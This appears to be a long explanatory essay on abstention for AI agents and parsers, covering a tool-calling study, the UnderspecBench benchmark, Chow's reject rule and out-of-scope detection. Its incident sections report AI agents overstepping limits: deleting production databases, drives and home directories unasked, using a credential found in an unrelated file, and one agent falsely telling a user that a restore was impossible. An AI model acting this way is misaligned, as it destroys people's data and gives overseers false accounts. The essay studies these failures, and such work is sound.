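All five models appear to have mastered the skill in the first column, where the tools were chosen at random. Such tools differ from the request in both subject and parameters, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. The researchers therefore ran a more controlled test, in which they kept the request and the tool's purpose the same and changed a single parameter. In the Spider-Man example, they could replace "region" with a parameter for whether to include downloadable extras. Replacing a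 parameter left the tool as useless as before, but reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls from 53.4% to 23.2%. Removing a parameter, so that one detail of the request had no match in the tool, reduced the rate to 26.1%. Adding a parameter that the request did not mention reduced it only to 46.2%. Qwen3-8B therefore avoided wrong calls mainly when the tool had no parameter for a detail in the request, and much less when the request had no value for one of the tool's parameters.

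Similar wording in the request and the tool's description does not explain the effect. The researchers moved some details from the parameters into the description, so that a tool for recommending sandals became a tool for recommending male sandals. The description then matched the request more closely, but the models made fewer wrong calls because they had fewer parameters to fill.

### Two competing signals inside the model

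The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to pass information between parts of their input. The researchers estimated how much each attention link pushed the model towards a call or a refusal. They repeated this on altered cases, where supplying the right tool or replacing a parameter had reversed the model's decision. The links whose influence changed most between the original and altered cases formed two groups.

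One group, which the study calls the semantic pathway, appears to check whether the tool serves the user's goal, and pushes the model towards refusing. The other, the structural pathway, appears to match details in the request to the tool's parameters, and pushes the model towards making a call. When a model made a wrong call, its structural pathway was stronger and its semantic pathway weaker than when it refused. Strengthening or weakening either pathway also changed the rate of wrong calls in the expected direction, which is better evidence than the correlation alone that the pathways affect the decision.

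The researchers therefore strengthened the semantic pathway and weakened the structural one. On templates not used to find the pathways, the average rate of wrong calls across all models and versions fell from 56.3% to 10.7%. Scores on a separate test of ordinary tool use fell by at most four percentage points. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so developers who use a model through an API normally can't apply it.

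Simpler remedies had mixed results. Instructing the models to point out when no tool was suitable reduced wrong calls by 11 percentage points on average, but did not help ToolACE-2.5-8B on the basic set. Showing Qwen3-8B a complete example of a correct refusal more than doubled its wrong calls on that set, from 30.4% to 63.7%. The researchers suggest that the example may have strengthened the bias by adding another complete set of matching details. Further training on refusals worked best, reducing the rate to 1.4%. Unlike the reject symbol that Bacciu and colleagues tried, it worked on unfamiliar tools, although the new cases were built the same way as the training cases.

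All five models in the main tests were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers had also switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In an appendix, they report that switching it on for a small subset of the cases reduced wrong calls but did not eliminate them. The rate fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B.

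Greater size did not help within the same family. On the version with one additional parameter, Qwen3-32B made wrong calls in 62.2% of cases, slightly more than any of the three smaller models. Qwen3-32B is still far smaller than the leading models of 2026, whose behaviour when a tool is missing needs separate tests. SABEval also gives the model only one tool and one message, whereas a deployed agent may have dozens of tools and may be able to ask the user what they meant.

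## What a wrong but plausible command costs

If a traveller asks for seat 23A and the system replies that it cannot change seats, the traveller loses a minute and has to contact the airline some other way. If the system runs `switchFlight` instead, the traveller may find out only at the airport, when the original flight is full. The argument for abstaining is that the second outcome is much worse than the first. It has four premises:

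1. The wrong command runs without a warning, whereas an error message makes clear that something has gone wrong.
2. The user may not notice the mistake.
3. Later steps build on the wrong result.
4. Some actions are impossible to undo.

All four could be true of the traveller's flight change. Other commands meet only some of these conditions, and a few meet none.

### Testing the premises

When a system misparses a request, the resulting command usually runs without warning, because the software executing it cannot recognise the mistake. But software can warn about a dangerous action without knowing what the user wanted. For example, a booking system could ask for confirmation before every cancellation, which would give a traveller who had asked about seats a chance to object.

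The second premise is most convincing for wrong answers. Most people would spot the mistake if a database listed Covid as Columbus's cause of death, but they could not spot it for someone they had never heard of. Deletions are easier to notice, though users may still notice them late. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to delete unnecessary files in a project folder. The agent began deleting the laptop's entire C: drive. The user realised this only when error messages appeared for files the agent had no permission to delete, and estimates the loss at 700 GB.

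The third premise matters most for agents, which choose each step based on earlier results. Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to reorganise a folder. The agent failed to create a new directory but treated the attempt as successful. It then moved the files to a destination that did not exist, which destroyed them. This case also weakens the contrast between misparses and error messages. The first step failed, as an unsupported command should, but this did not protect the user because the agent misinterpreted the failure.

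Later steps can also expose a mistake. An airline's confirmation email might show the traveller the wrong flight while there is still time to change it back.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the system that carries out the command. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer of Railway, which hosts other companies' software and databases, asked for help with a storage volume deleted on 13 April 2026. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the company's programming interface (API) were immediate and permanent, whereas customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to recover it. Agents often work through APIs, so they can bypass protections that companies built for people.

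Even so, data that seems permanently lost may be recoverable. Adversa AI also describes how an agent made by the company Replit deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives. The agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and it worked. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that another developer lost two websites and 2.5 years of records, which Amazon's support staff helped to restore within about a day. Neither user could have known beforehand that recovery would succeed.

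A wrong but plausible command can be harmless or even welcome when none of the premises applies. Suppose a traveller asks for morning flights to San Francisco and the system, which cannot filter by time, lists all of that day's flights there. The traveller can see which flights leave later and ignore them. The list is more useful than an error message, and there is nothing to undo. Allen and colleagues' train-route system could safely guess for much the same reason.

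The argument therefore supports caution about commands that would do harm if wrong, not a general preference for error messages. For example, a system should need more confidence to cancel a flight than to list flights.

### Guessed targets and misread requests

The best-known accidents of 2026 involve coding agents that deleted files or databases. These accidents aren't necessarily misparses, because a deletion can go wrong in three ways. The agent can misread what the user wants done, guess wrongly which object to act on, or get both right and still write a command with an effect it did not foresee. Abstention helps mainly with the first two.

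PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is a first-hand account by the company's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, where PocketOS tests changes before customers see them, the agent found that some login credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent Railway's API a `volumeDelete` command.

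The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume. Deleting everything took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It chose deletion as a step in a different task and guessed what the command would affect. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the parts of the story that come from the chatbot. A language model's later explanation may sound convincing without describing what caused the action. But Railway confirms the deletion. On the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab reproduces the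 command and states that the agent found the token on the user's machine.

The agent could have prevented this loss by stopping when the credentials did not match and reporting the problem, which would have delayed PocketOS briefly. One of its instructions, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. Git is a program that tracks changes to files, so the rule did not cover deleting a Railway volume.

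The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, but too late to spare anyone that work. It also changed its API so that customers can reverse a deletion within 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

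In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another Railway customer, johanstivenrengifo, describes what looks like a misread request. The customer asked Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the database and the disk that held its data, then set up an empty replacement. The post is only a few sentences long and does not quote the original request, which may have been less clear than this account suggests. If the customer did ask only for an analysis, the agent should have reported its findings and asked before replacing anything.

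### Right intentions carried out wrongly

The loss of about 48,000 files in September 2026 had a different cause. A developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed historical stock-option data. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the instructions included "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". The developer described the incident on Reddit, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared, so the details now come from news reports.

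InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) (the title means "I broke something") gives a detailed account. The developer had set eleven repair jobs, and the first ten went well. The last involved rebuilding the mirror, a test copy of the files. It contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's working files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the junctions and deleted what it found. It deleted roughly 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 were working files. The agent also destroyed the stored file contents that Git would have needed to restore the working files, and the whole process took 103 seconds.

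Clearing out the mirror was part of the job, so the agent had the right task and target. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a French report, attributes the loss to a cleanup script written by the agent that did not recognise the junctions. A human programmer who understood the instructions perfectly could have made the same mistake.

Abstention would probably not have helped here. The request was clear and within the agent's competence, as far as anyone could tell, and ten similar jobs had gone well. If the agent had asked "Shall I delete the old mirror?", the developer would have had no reason to refuse, because the question would not have mentioned the dangerous detail in the script. Either a script that checked for junctions or an account without permission to delete the working files would have prevented the loss.

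The same type of error can occur in a single short command. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a November 2025 report in which Claude Code accidentally created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. In a Unix shell, an unquoted `~` means the user's home directory, so the command targeted all the user's personal files. The agent was right to try to remove the stray folder, and quoting the name would have made the command safe.

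OpenAI found a similar fault in its own agent. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on several reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Most often, the model had tried to create a temporary directory by changing `$HOME`, the setting for the location of the user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off its protections.

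In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Cross reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions. Nobody has publicly established which stage failed. Claude may have chosen the wrong files, in which case asking Baude first could have prevented the deletion, or it may have chosen the right files and used a faulty command. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's apology, which blamed its own "carelessness" but does not identify the cause. Cross notes that neither the model nor the way it accessed the files is public.

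These accidents became news because the losses were dramatic, so they are poor evidence of how often agents make mistakes. Reporters are unlikely to cover an agent that moves a traveller to the wrong flight. Controlled tests give a better idea of how often agents guess when they should ask.

### Measuring guesses with UnderspecBench

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) presents UnderspecBench, the most detailed test of this kind. It covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. It has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or restarting a service. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The benchmark tests what agents do when a supported request leaves out something they need to know. It does not test unsupported requests,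 because an agent can carry out all these tasks.

The researchers varied the instructions for each task in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels. At the clearest, the instruction states exactly what to do. At the other levels it gives less context and includes hints that the agent is working on a live system.
- **Target** also has four levels. The clearest instruction names one object in full, while a vague one uses a phrase such as "the old one", which could refer to several.
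- **Possible damage** has two levels. The action affects either a contained, low-impact part of the system or a shared one where a mistake would spread to other people and be impossible to undo.

Combining the levels gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts across all tasks. The researchers wrote each task's clearest version by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same across all 32, so any difference in an agent's behaviour should come from the wording.

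Each agent worked in an isolated container (a self-contained software environment) with confirmation requests turned off. The agents used some real tools, such as Git, and simulated versions of larger services. After each run, a program compared the state of the system before and after to check whether the agent had performed the intended action, whether it had changed a wrong object, and whether it had done anything broader or more destructive than necessary. A run was a safe success only if the agent performed the intended action and did neither of the other two things. If it did either, the run was an overstep. An agent that deleted the right branch along with two others would have overstepped, even though it had completed the task.

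The researchers tested three models in three harnesses, in five combinations. All figures in this table are percentages of all runs:

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
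| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

All five agents overstepped more often than they succeeded safely. The study's abstract reports that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range was 27.0–46.3%.

DeepSeek-v4 acted far more often than the others, so it had both the most safe successes and the most oversteps. A benchmark that counted only successes would rank it first. But it overstepped in 55.8% of the runs in which it acted, about the same rate as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Its higher success rate therefore came from attempting more tasks, not from choosing actions more accurately.

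### What made the agents overstep

The next table pools results from all five combinations, counting only the runs in which an agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 has the most weight in these averages. The last two columns overlap because one run can contain both mistakes.

| Instruction | Safe success (%) | Wrong target (%) | Too broad or destructive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest target | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
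| Least clear target | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Clearest intent | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Least clear intent | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Less possible damage | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| More possible damage | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

An unclear target did the most harm. Ji and colleagues report that agents looked for a plausible object nearby and acted on it without checking which one the user meant. Unclear intent did less harm, because an agent can often work out what a vague instruction means if it refers to only one object.

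The fall in safe success from 67.9% to 8.6% partly reflects the design of the test. The scoring program accepted only one target even when the instruction could refer to several, so an agent that acted on the vaguest instructions was likely to fail. How often the agents acted is more telling, because it fell only from 70.9% of runs with the clearest target to 59.5% with the least clear. Combining these figures shows that oversteps rose from about 23% of all runs to about 54%. A person who became only slightly less likely to act as the target became less clear would also have made many more mistakes.

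The amount of possible damage barely affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. This is a weaker test than the one for targets, because it compares only two levels of damage and the agents may have missed the cue. But the difference was small for all five combinations. This is worrying because, by the harm argument, agents should be more cautious when a mistake would do more damage.

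The type of system mattered much more. The scoring program found overly broad or destructive actions in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing a team's work list, and in at most 37.6% on any other type of task that dealt with separate objects. The rate was 59.8% for deploying software and directing traffic, and 77.2% for managing infrastructure and monitoring. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to shared controls. Deleting the wrong branch affects only that branch, whereas changing a routing rule can affect every service that depends on it. This is plausible, but the tasks may also differ in difficulty. The researchers treat the infrastructure figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it is based on few tasks.

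These figures can't be used to predict how often accidents happen at companies, where agents may need approval and where staff and records can provide context that the test leaves out. Two of the three models were also their makers' small versions. The benchmark is better evidence of what makes agents guess than of how often the strongest agents guess.

### When agents asked instead

When an agent did not act, the researchers used a language model to classify its final message. A human reviewer agreed with 85 of 100 classifications. Agents almost never refused outright (at most 2.5% of runs for any combination). Instead, they asked a question or stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run (a trial that changes nothing).

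Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. The pattern for intent was less regular. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs with the clearest intent and in 63.1% at the third level, but in only 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, whereas a very vague instruction does not. Greater possible damage makes a mistake more serious but doesn't create missing information to ask about, and it had little effect on how often agents asked.

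The model mattered most. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 hardly ever asked. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user. They did not test this by adding or removing the tool, and the two harnesses may differ in other ways.

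They recommend choosing a harness with such a tool, but their results do not show that it reduces harm. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, although it asked three times as often in Codex. Its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. On balance, the extra questions replaced unfinished work and correct actions, while wrong actions stayed about as frequent. Some of those questions may still have been worth asking, since the benchmark gives no credit for a good question. To reduce oversteps, though, the model would have had to ask when it was about to act wrongly.

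## When declining is better than acting

A system cannot be certain that it is about to run the wrong command, but it may be able to estimate the chance and weigh it against the downside of refusing. The standard rule for this comes from Chow, who described it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow worked on character recognition, and the rule determines when a machine should pass a smudged letter to a person instead of guessing.

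### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct action costs nothing, a wrong action costs w and any refusal costs r. Let p be the probability that the parser's command is right. If the system runs the command, it pays w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)w. If it refuses, it pays r. Running the command is cheaper when

(1 − p)w < r, or equivalently p > 1 − r/w.

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so it is convenient to count a refusal as 1. The costs below are illustrative:

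| Command | Cost of a wrong action (w) | Act only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| List flights | 2 | 50% |
| Change a flight | 20 | 95% |
| Delete a database permanently | 1,000 | 99.9% |

If a wrong action is no worse than a refusal, the threshold for acting is zero or lower, and the system should always act. This may be true of an airline's system that lists a whole day's flights when the traveller wanted only the morning ones.

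The probability p must account for everything that could make the command wrong, including the possibility that the request is unsupported. In the earlier example, `switchFlight` got 93% for the seat request, but only relative to the other four actions. If there is a 10% chance that the request is supported, p is about 0.93 × 0.10, or 9%, which is too low even for a lookup.

In *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about voice assistants. Acting on a spoken command is right only if the speaker was addressing the assistant, had the authority to give the command and was heard correctly. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is about 86%. Latif and colleagues adapt Chow's rule to a choice between acting and asking the user a question. A correct action gains 1 point,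 and asking a question loses 0.3. The assistant should then act only if its chance of being right is above 85% when a wrong action loses 1 point, or above 97% when it loses 10. At 86%, it should act in the first case, though only just, and ask in the second.

### Coverage and selective risk

A threshold determines both how often a system acts and how often it is wrong. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a measure for each. Coverage is the share of requests on which the system acts. Selective risk is the average loss on those requests, which is the error rate if all errors count equally. A system that acts on 800 of 1,000 requests and gets 40 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%.

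Selective risk and coverage can each mislead on their own, because a system can reduce its selective risk just by refusing more. A risk–coverage curve plots the two against each other as the threshold changes. It runs from the point where the system acts on every request to the point where it makes no errors, though it may have to refuse every request to guarantee that. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that such total refusal can be necessary even with linear classifiers, a simple and common type.

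The following curve comes from Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. A simple classifier sent requests for IT support to one of eight departments, or left them for a person to sort. A correct choice cost nothing, a ticket left for a person cost 1 and a wrong choice cost 5. The results are for 9,567 tickets that the classifier had not seen in training:

| Confidence needed to act | Coverage (%) | Selective risk (%) | Average cost per ticket |
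|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 15.3 | 0.763 |
| 0.50 | 81.0 | 7.9 | 0.510 |
| 0.60 | 70.5 | 5.0 | 0.472 |
| 0.70 | 60.1 | 3.2 | 0.494 |
| 0.80 | 48.7 | 1.8 | 0.556 |
| 0.90 | 33.7 | 0.6 | 0.673 |

The first refusals reduce risk the most. Reducing coverage by 19 points roughly halves the selective risk, from 15.3% to 7.9%. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces coverage by another 15 points but lowers the risk by little more than one point.

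The cost is lowest at 0.60. With these costs, refusing a ticket is worthwhile if its chance of error is above r/w, or 20%. Moving from 0.50 to 0.60 refuses another 10.5% of tickets, about 27% of which the classifier would have got wrong, so this move saves money. Moving from 0.60 to 0.70 refuses another 10.4%, but the classifier would have got only about 15% of those wrong, so this move wastes money. This is an instance of a general result of Chow's. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the best possible trade-off between errors and refusals equals the rejection threshold at each point.

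Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.80 for these costs, but 0.60 worked better because this classifier's confidence scores were too low. When its score was between 0.60 and 0.70, it was right about 85% of the time. The 80% in Chow's rule is the true probability of being right, so a developer has to find out which score corresponds to it.

A threshold cannot make a weak parser useful. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, added a monitor to language models that answered questions from hospital records. Without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini answered 84% of questions and got 48% of its answers right. At the monitor's strictest setting, its accuracy rose to 95%, but it answered only 3% of questions. The ticket classifier also reached 95% accuracy while acting on 70.5% of tickets, though its task was different.

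Refusing everything can be close to the best available policy. Song and colleagues gave one point for a correct answer or a correct refusal and, at the strictest setting, deducted nine for a mistake. GPT-4o, the stronger model, averaged −3.02 points per question without the monitor. With the monitor, it refused almost everything and scored 0.03, the same as a system that refused every question.

### How common unsupported requests are

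The value of a detector depends on the requests it receives as well as on its accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsupported requests and wrongly stops 3% of supported ones. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the parser handles supported requests perfectly and that every unsupported request the detector misses leads to a wrong action. For 1,000 requests, the results are:

| | 200 unsupported | 10 unsupported |
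|---|---|---|
| Unsupported requests caught | 180 | 9 |
| Unsupported requests let through | 20 | 1 |
| Supported requests refused | 24 | about 30 |
| Total refusals | 204 | about 39 |
| Share of refusals that are false | 12% | 77% |

With 200 unsupported requests, the detector prevents 180 wrong actions but causes 204 refusals. It is worthwhile if 180w is more than 204r, so w must exceed about 1.13r, which is true of almost any wrong action. With 10 unsupported requests, it prevents 9 wrong actions and causes about 39 refusals, so w must exceed about 4.3r. The detector is then still worthwhile for flight changes, where w is 20r, but not for lookups, where w is 2r. If only one request in 1,000 were unsupported, w would have to exceed about 34r, and the detector would no longer be worthwhile for flight changes either.

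When unsupported requests are rare, 77% of the requests that the detector flags are supported, so p, the probability that a flagged request is supported, is 77%. Under Chow's rule, the system should refuse a flagged request only if the threshold for the action is higher than 77%.

Song and colleagues observed the effect of the prevalence of unanswerable questions in their system, which checks separately for unanswerable questions and wrong answers. About 3% of the questions in their test set were unanswerable, and the check for them contributed only 4% of the system's improvement for GPT-4o with a one-point penalty for each mistake. When they reweighted the results to make 33% of questions unanswerable, that check contributed about half of the improvement.

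A detector that seems useful on a benchmark can therefore be a nuisance in practice. A fifth of Ferguson and colleagues' test queries were unsupported, but a real airline might receive far fewer, so its developers need to measure the rate in their own traffic. Detection may also be less accurate than in this example. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that a model should perform with near-identical tasks that it should decline. On average, leading models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should perform but only 59.1% of those they should decline.

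### If nobody knows the costs

Developers rarely know how much harm a wrong action does. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match a test's penalties to real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. The airline's developers know their application and can ask their users, so their task is easier, but they would still be guessing at a figure such as 20.

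A rough guess at the threshold may be enough, since any threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 came within about 8% of the lowest cost in Gupta's results. Gupta also tried 16 combinations of costs, using separate data to choose a policy for each. In 14 of them, the chosen policy cost less than both acting on every ticket and refusing every ticket.

Developers can also use past conversations to estimate how much harm each kind of error does. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, did this for a telephone system that reserved conference rooms. They related the number of each kind of error to the success of the whole conversation, then set a separate rejection threshold for each stage of the dialogue. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, contrasts this with the usual practice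 of picking an arbitrary threshold. One commercial speech recogniser came with a threshold of 45 out of 100 and a strong recommendation not to change it.

Another approach is to set a limit instead of naming costs. The model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) maximises coverage while keeping selective risk below a target. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the reverse, a cap on the share of refusals. These limits are easier to discuss, but they still involve a judgement about costs. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, points out that anyone who picks a threshold directly implicitly assumes some set of costs and benefits.

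Harm to other people is harder to account for. The car-rental customers who suffered when PocketOS lost its database had never used the coding agent. Chow's rule works for any w, but a company that looks only at its own losses will set w too low. Estimates from past conversations also miss this harm, since a conversation can succeed for the user and harm someone else. Letting users set their own thresholds, as Horvitz's scheduling assistant LookOut did, is reasonable for a calendar but not for a shared database.

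### If the probability is wrong

Chow's rule depends on a reliable p, but p is least reliable for unfamiliar requests, which include many unsupported ones. The 93% for `switchFlight` is an example of an unreliable p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For the airline, that would mean a separate threshold for each action.

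The rule does not require an exact probability, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that a system with a threshold of 80% does not need to distinguish a p of 88% from one of 96%. It only needs a score with a cutoff that separates most right commands from most wrong ones. The developer can find the cutoff from examples, as Gupta did, even if the score is consistently too high or too low.

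Changing the confidence threshold does not help if the score fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. In one of Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence score of 1.0 and was right 46% of the time, so any threshold would accept either all its answers or none. A similar failure can affect only unsupported requests. If seat changes are unsupported and the examples used to set the threshold include none, a threshold that works well for flight changes may still let every seat change through.

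Very high thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that commands above a certain score are right at least 99.9% of the time, a developer would need to test about 3,000 such commands without a mistake. Few systems have records of that many deletions, and the records would have to resemble future requests. For permanent deletion, the 99.9% in the first table is therefore more a reason to distrust confidence scores than a practical setting.

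### If the system refuses too often

Chow's rule assigns each refusal a separate penalty of r, but refusals also change what users do next. Some will rephrase the request, as people did with the salary questions. If a detector catches 90% of unsupported requests and checks each wording independently, the chance that at least one gets through rises from 10% after one attempt to 27% after three. The checks would not be fully independent, but a user who varies the wording is in effect searching for a request the detector misses. When one gets through, the user is likely to mistake the resulting wrong command for success.

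Users may also turn the protection off. Suppose the developers of the airline system are considering a stricter detector that catches 95% of unsupported requests but wrongly stops 10% of supported ones. With 200 unsupported requests in 1,000 and w at 20r, it saves 3,530r compared with having no detector, while the original saves 3,396r. That advantage disappears if the extra refusals lead users to bypass the stricter detector for 4% of requests. If only 10 requests in 1,000 are unsupported, the stricter detector is worse even if nobody bypasses it, saving about 82r against the original's 141r.

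There is little direct evidence of how often false refusals lead users to ignore correct ones. Most of the users who lost home directories to OpenAI's agent had turned off its protections, but their reasons are unknown. Still, ignoring refusals is sensible when 77% of them are false, and users who learn to ignore them will also ignore the correct ones.

Developers should therefore count false refusals separately and include their later effects in r. Bohus reports that never rejecting what the user said might be better in some situations, and notes that a system can accept everything and confirm it explicitly. The wording of a refusal also matters. For example, "I can't change seats, but the airport desk can" gives the traveller a reason to stop trying.

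### If refusing does harm

A refusal can do far more harm than wasting a minute of someone's time. A traveller may have five minutes left to cancel a flight for a full refund, and a person in an emergency may have less. Latif and colleagues lower the threshold if a question might go unanswered and leaving it unanswered would be harmful. Horvitz notes that failing to act becomes worse as a user becomes more rushed, which also lowers the threshold.

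But urgency also makes wrong actions more harmful, because they leave the emergency unresolved. If w is written as r + h, where r is the harm of refusing and h is the extra harm of running the wrong command, the threshold becomes h/(r + h). For an ordinary flight change, r is 1 and h is 19, which gives 95% as before. If urgency raises r to 100 and h stays at 19, the threshold falls to 16%, so the system should act even on a command that is probably wrong, provided its chance of being right is above 16%.

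This argument for taking chances applies only to supported requests, where a doubtful command might be the right one. If someone asks the airline's system to call an ambulance, p is zero for every command it has, and running `switchFlight` would change their flight without getting them help. The best response is to refuse immediately and give the emergency number.

### Separate thresholds for each action

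The objections make any exact threshold hard to defend, but the comparison between actions still holds because it does not depend on precise costs. A single threshold for all actions will be too strict for lookups, too lax for deletions, or both. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of a refusal can differ for every input, so a system can also treat an urgent cancellation differently from a routine one.

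In a simulation of 200,000 requests, Latif and colleagues found that taking the risk of each action into account reduced wrong high-risk actions from 1.4% to at most 0.05%. The rate was still no more than 0.3% when they made the confidence scores unreliable. The simulation reflects their own assumptions, but tests on recorded speech also favored considering risk. In those tests, the system made about five times as many such errors when it had no information about risk.

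Developers can also make mistakes less harmful, as Railway did when it made deletions through its API reversible. If that made a wrong deletion as bad as 20 refusals instead of 1,000, the threshold for acting would fall from 99.9% to 95%, and a developer would need about 60 error-free examples, instead of 3,000, to check that the system meets it.

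## Recognising unsupported requests from their wording

Chow's rule needs the probability that a command is right. For an unsupported request such as "Change my seat to 23A", that probability is zero. A detector can look for such requests by examining the request alone, before the system acts on any command or even before the parser runs. This avoids relying on the parser's scores, which gave `switchFlight` 93% in the earlier example, but the detector has to work out from the wording which requests the schema supports.

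Developers mostly use three designs. They train a classifier with an extra "out of scope" class, measure how far a request is from known supported ones, or give a language model a written list of what the system can do.

### An "out of scope" class

The most direct design gives unsupported requests a class of their own. *Fallback and Human Handoff*, a guide for users of the Rasa chatbot toolkit, tells developers to define an `out_of_scope` intent and list example requests for it, such as "I want to order food" and "What is 2 + 2?". The classifier learns this intent in the same way as the others.

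The weakness of learning from examples is that unsupported requests have nothing in common except that the schema can't express them, whereas requests to cancel a flight resemble one another. Learning to reject food orders and arithmetic questions therefore teaches a classifier little about rejecting seat changes.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues measured the problem in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) with a benchmark called CLINC150, which researchers still use in 2026. It contains 22,500 requests covering 150 intents in areas such as banking, travel and cooking, plus 1,200 requests that match none of the intents. The unsupported requests include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Such requests are laborious to collect because someone has to check each one against all 150 intents. When crowd workers were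 given prompts meant to produce unsupported requests, only about 69% of the requests they wrote were unsupported.

The table gives some of the results. BERT is an early language model, small by current standards.

| Method | Unsupported examples used | Supported requests classified correctly (%) | Unsupported requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class | 100 in training | 96.9 | 40.3 |
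| BERT, extra class | 250 in training | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Rasa, extra class | 250 in training | 90.9 | 66.0 |
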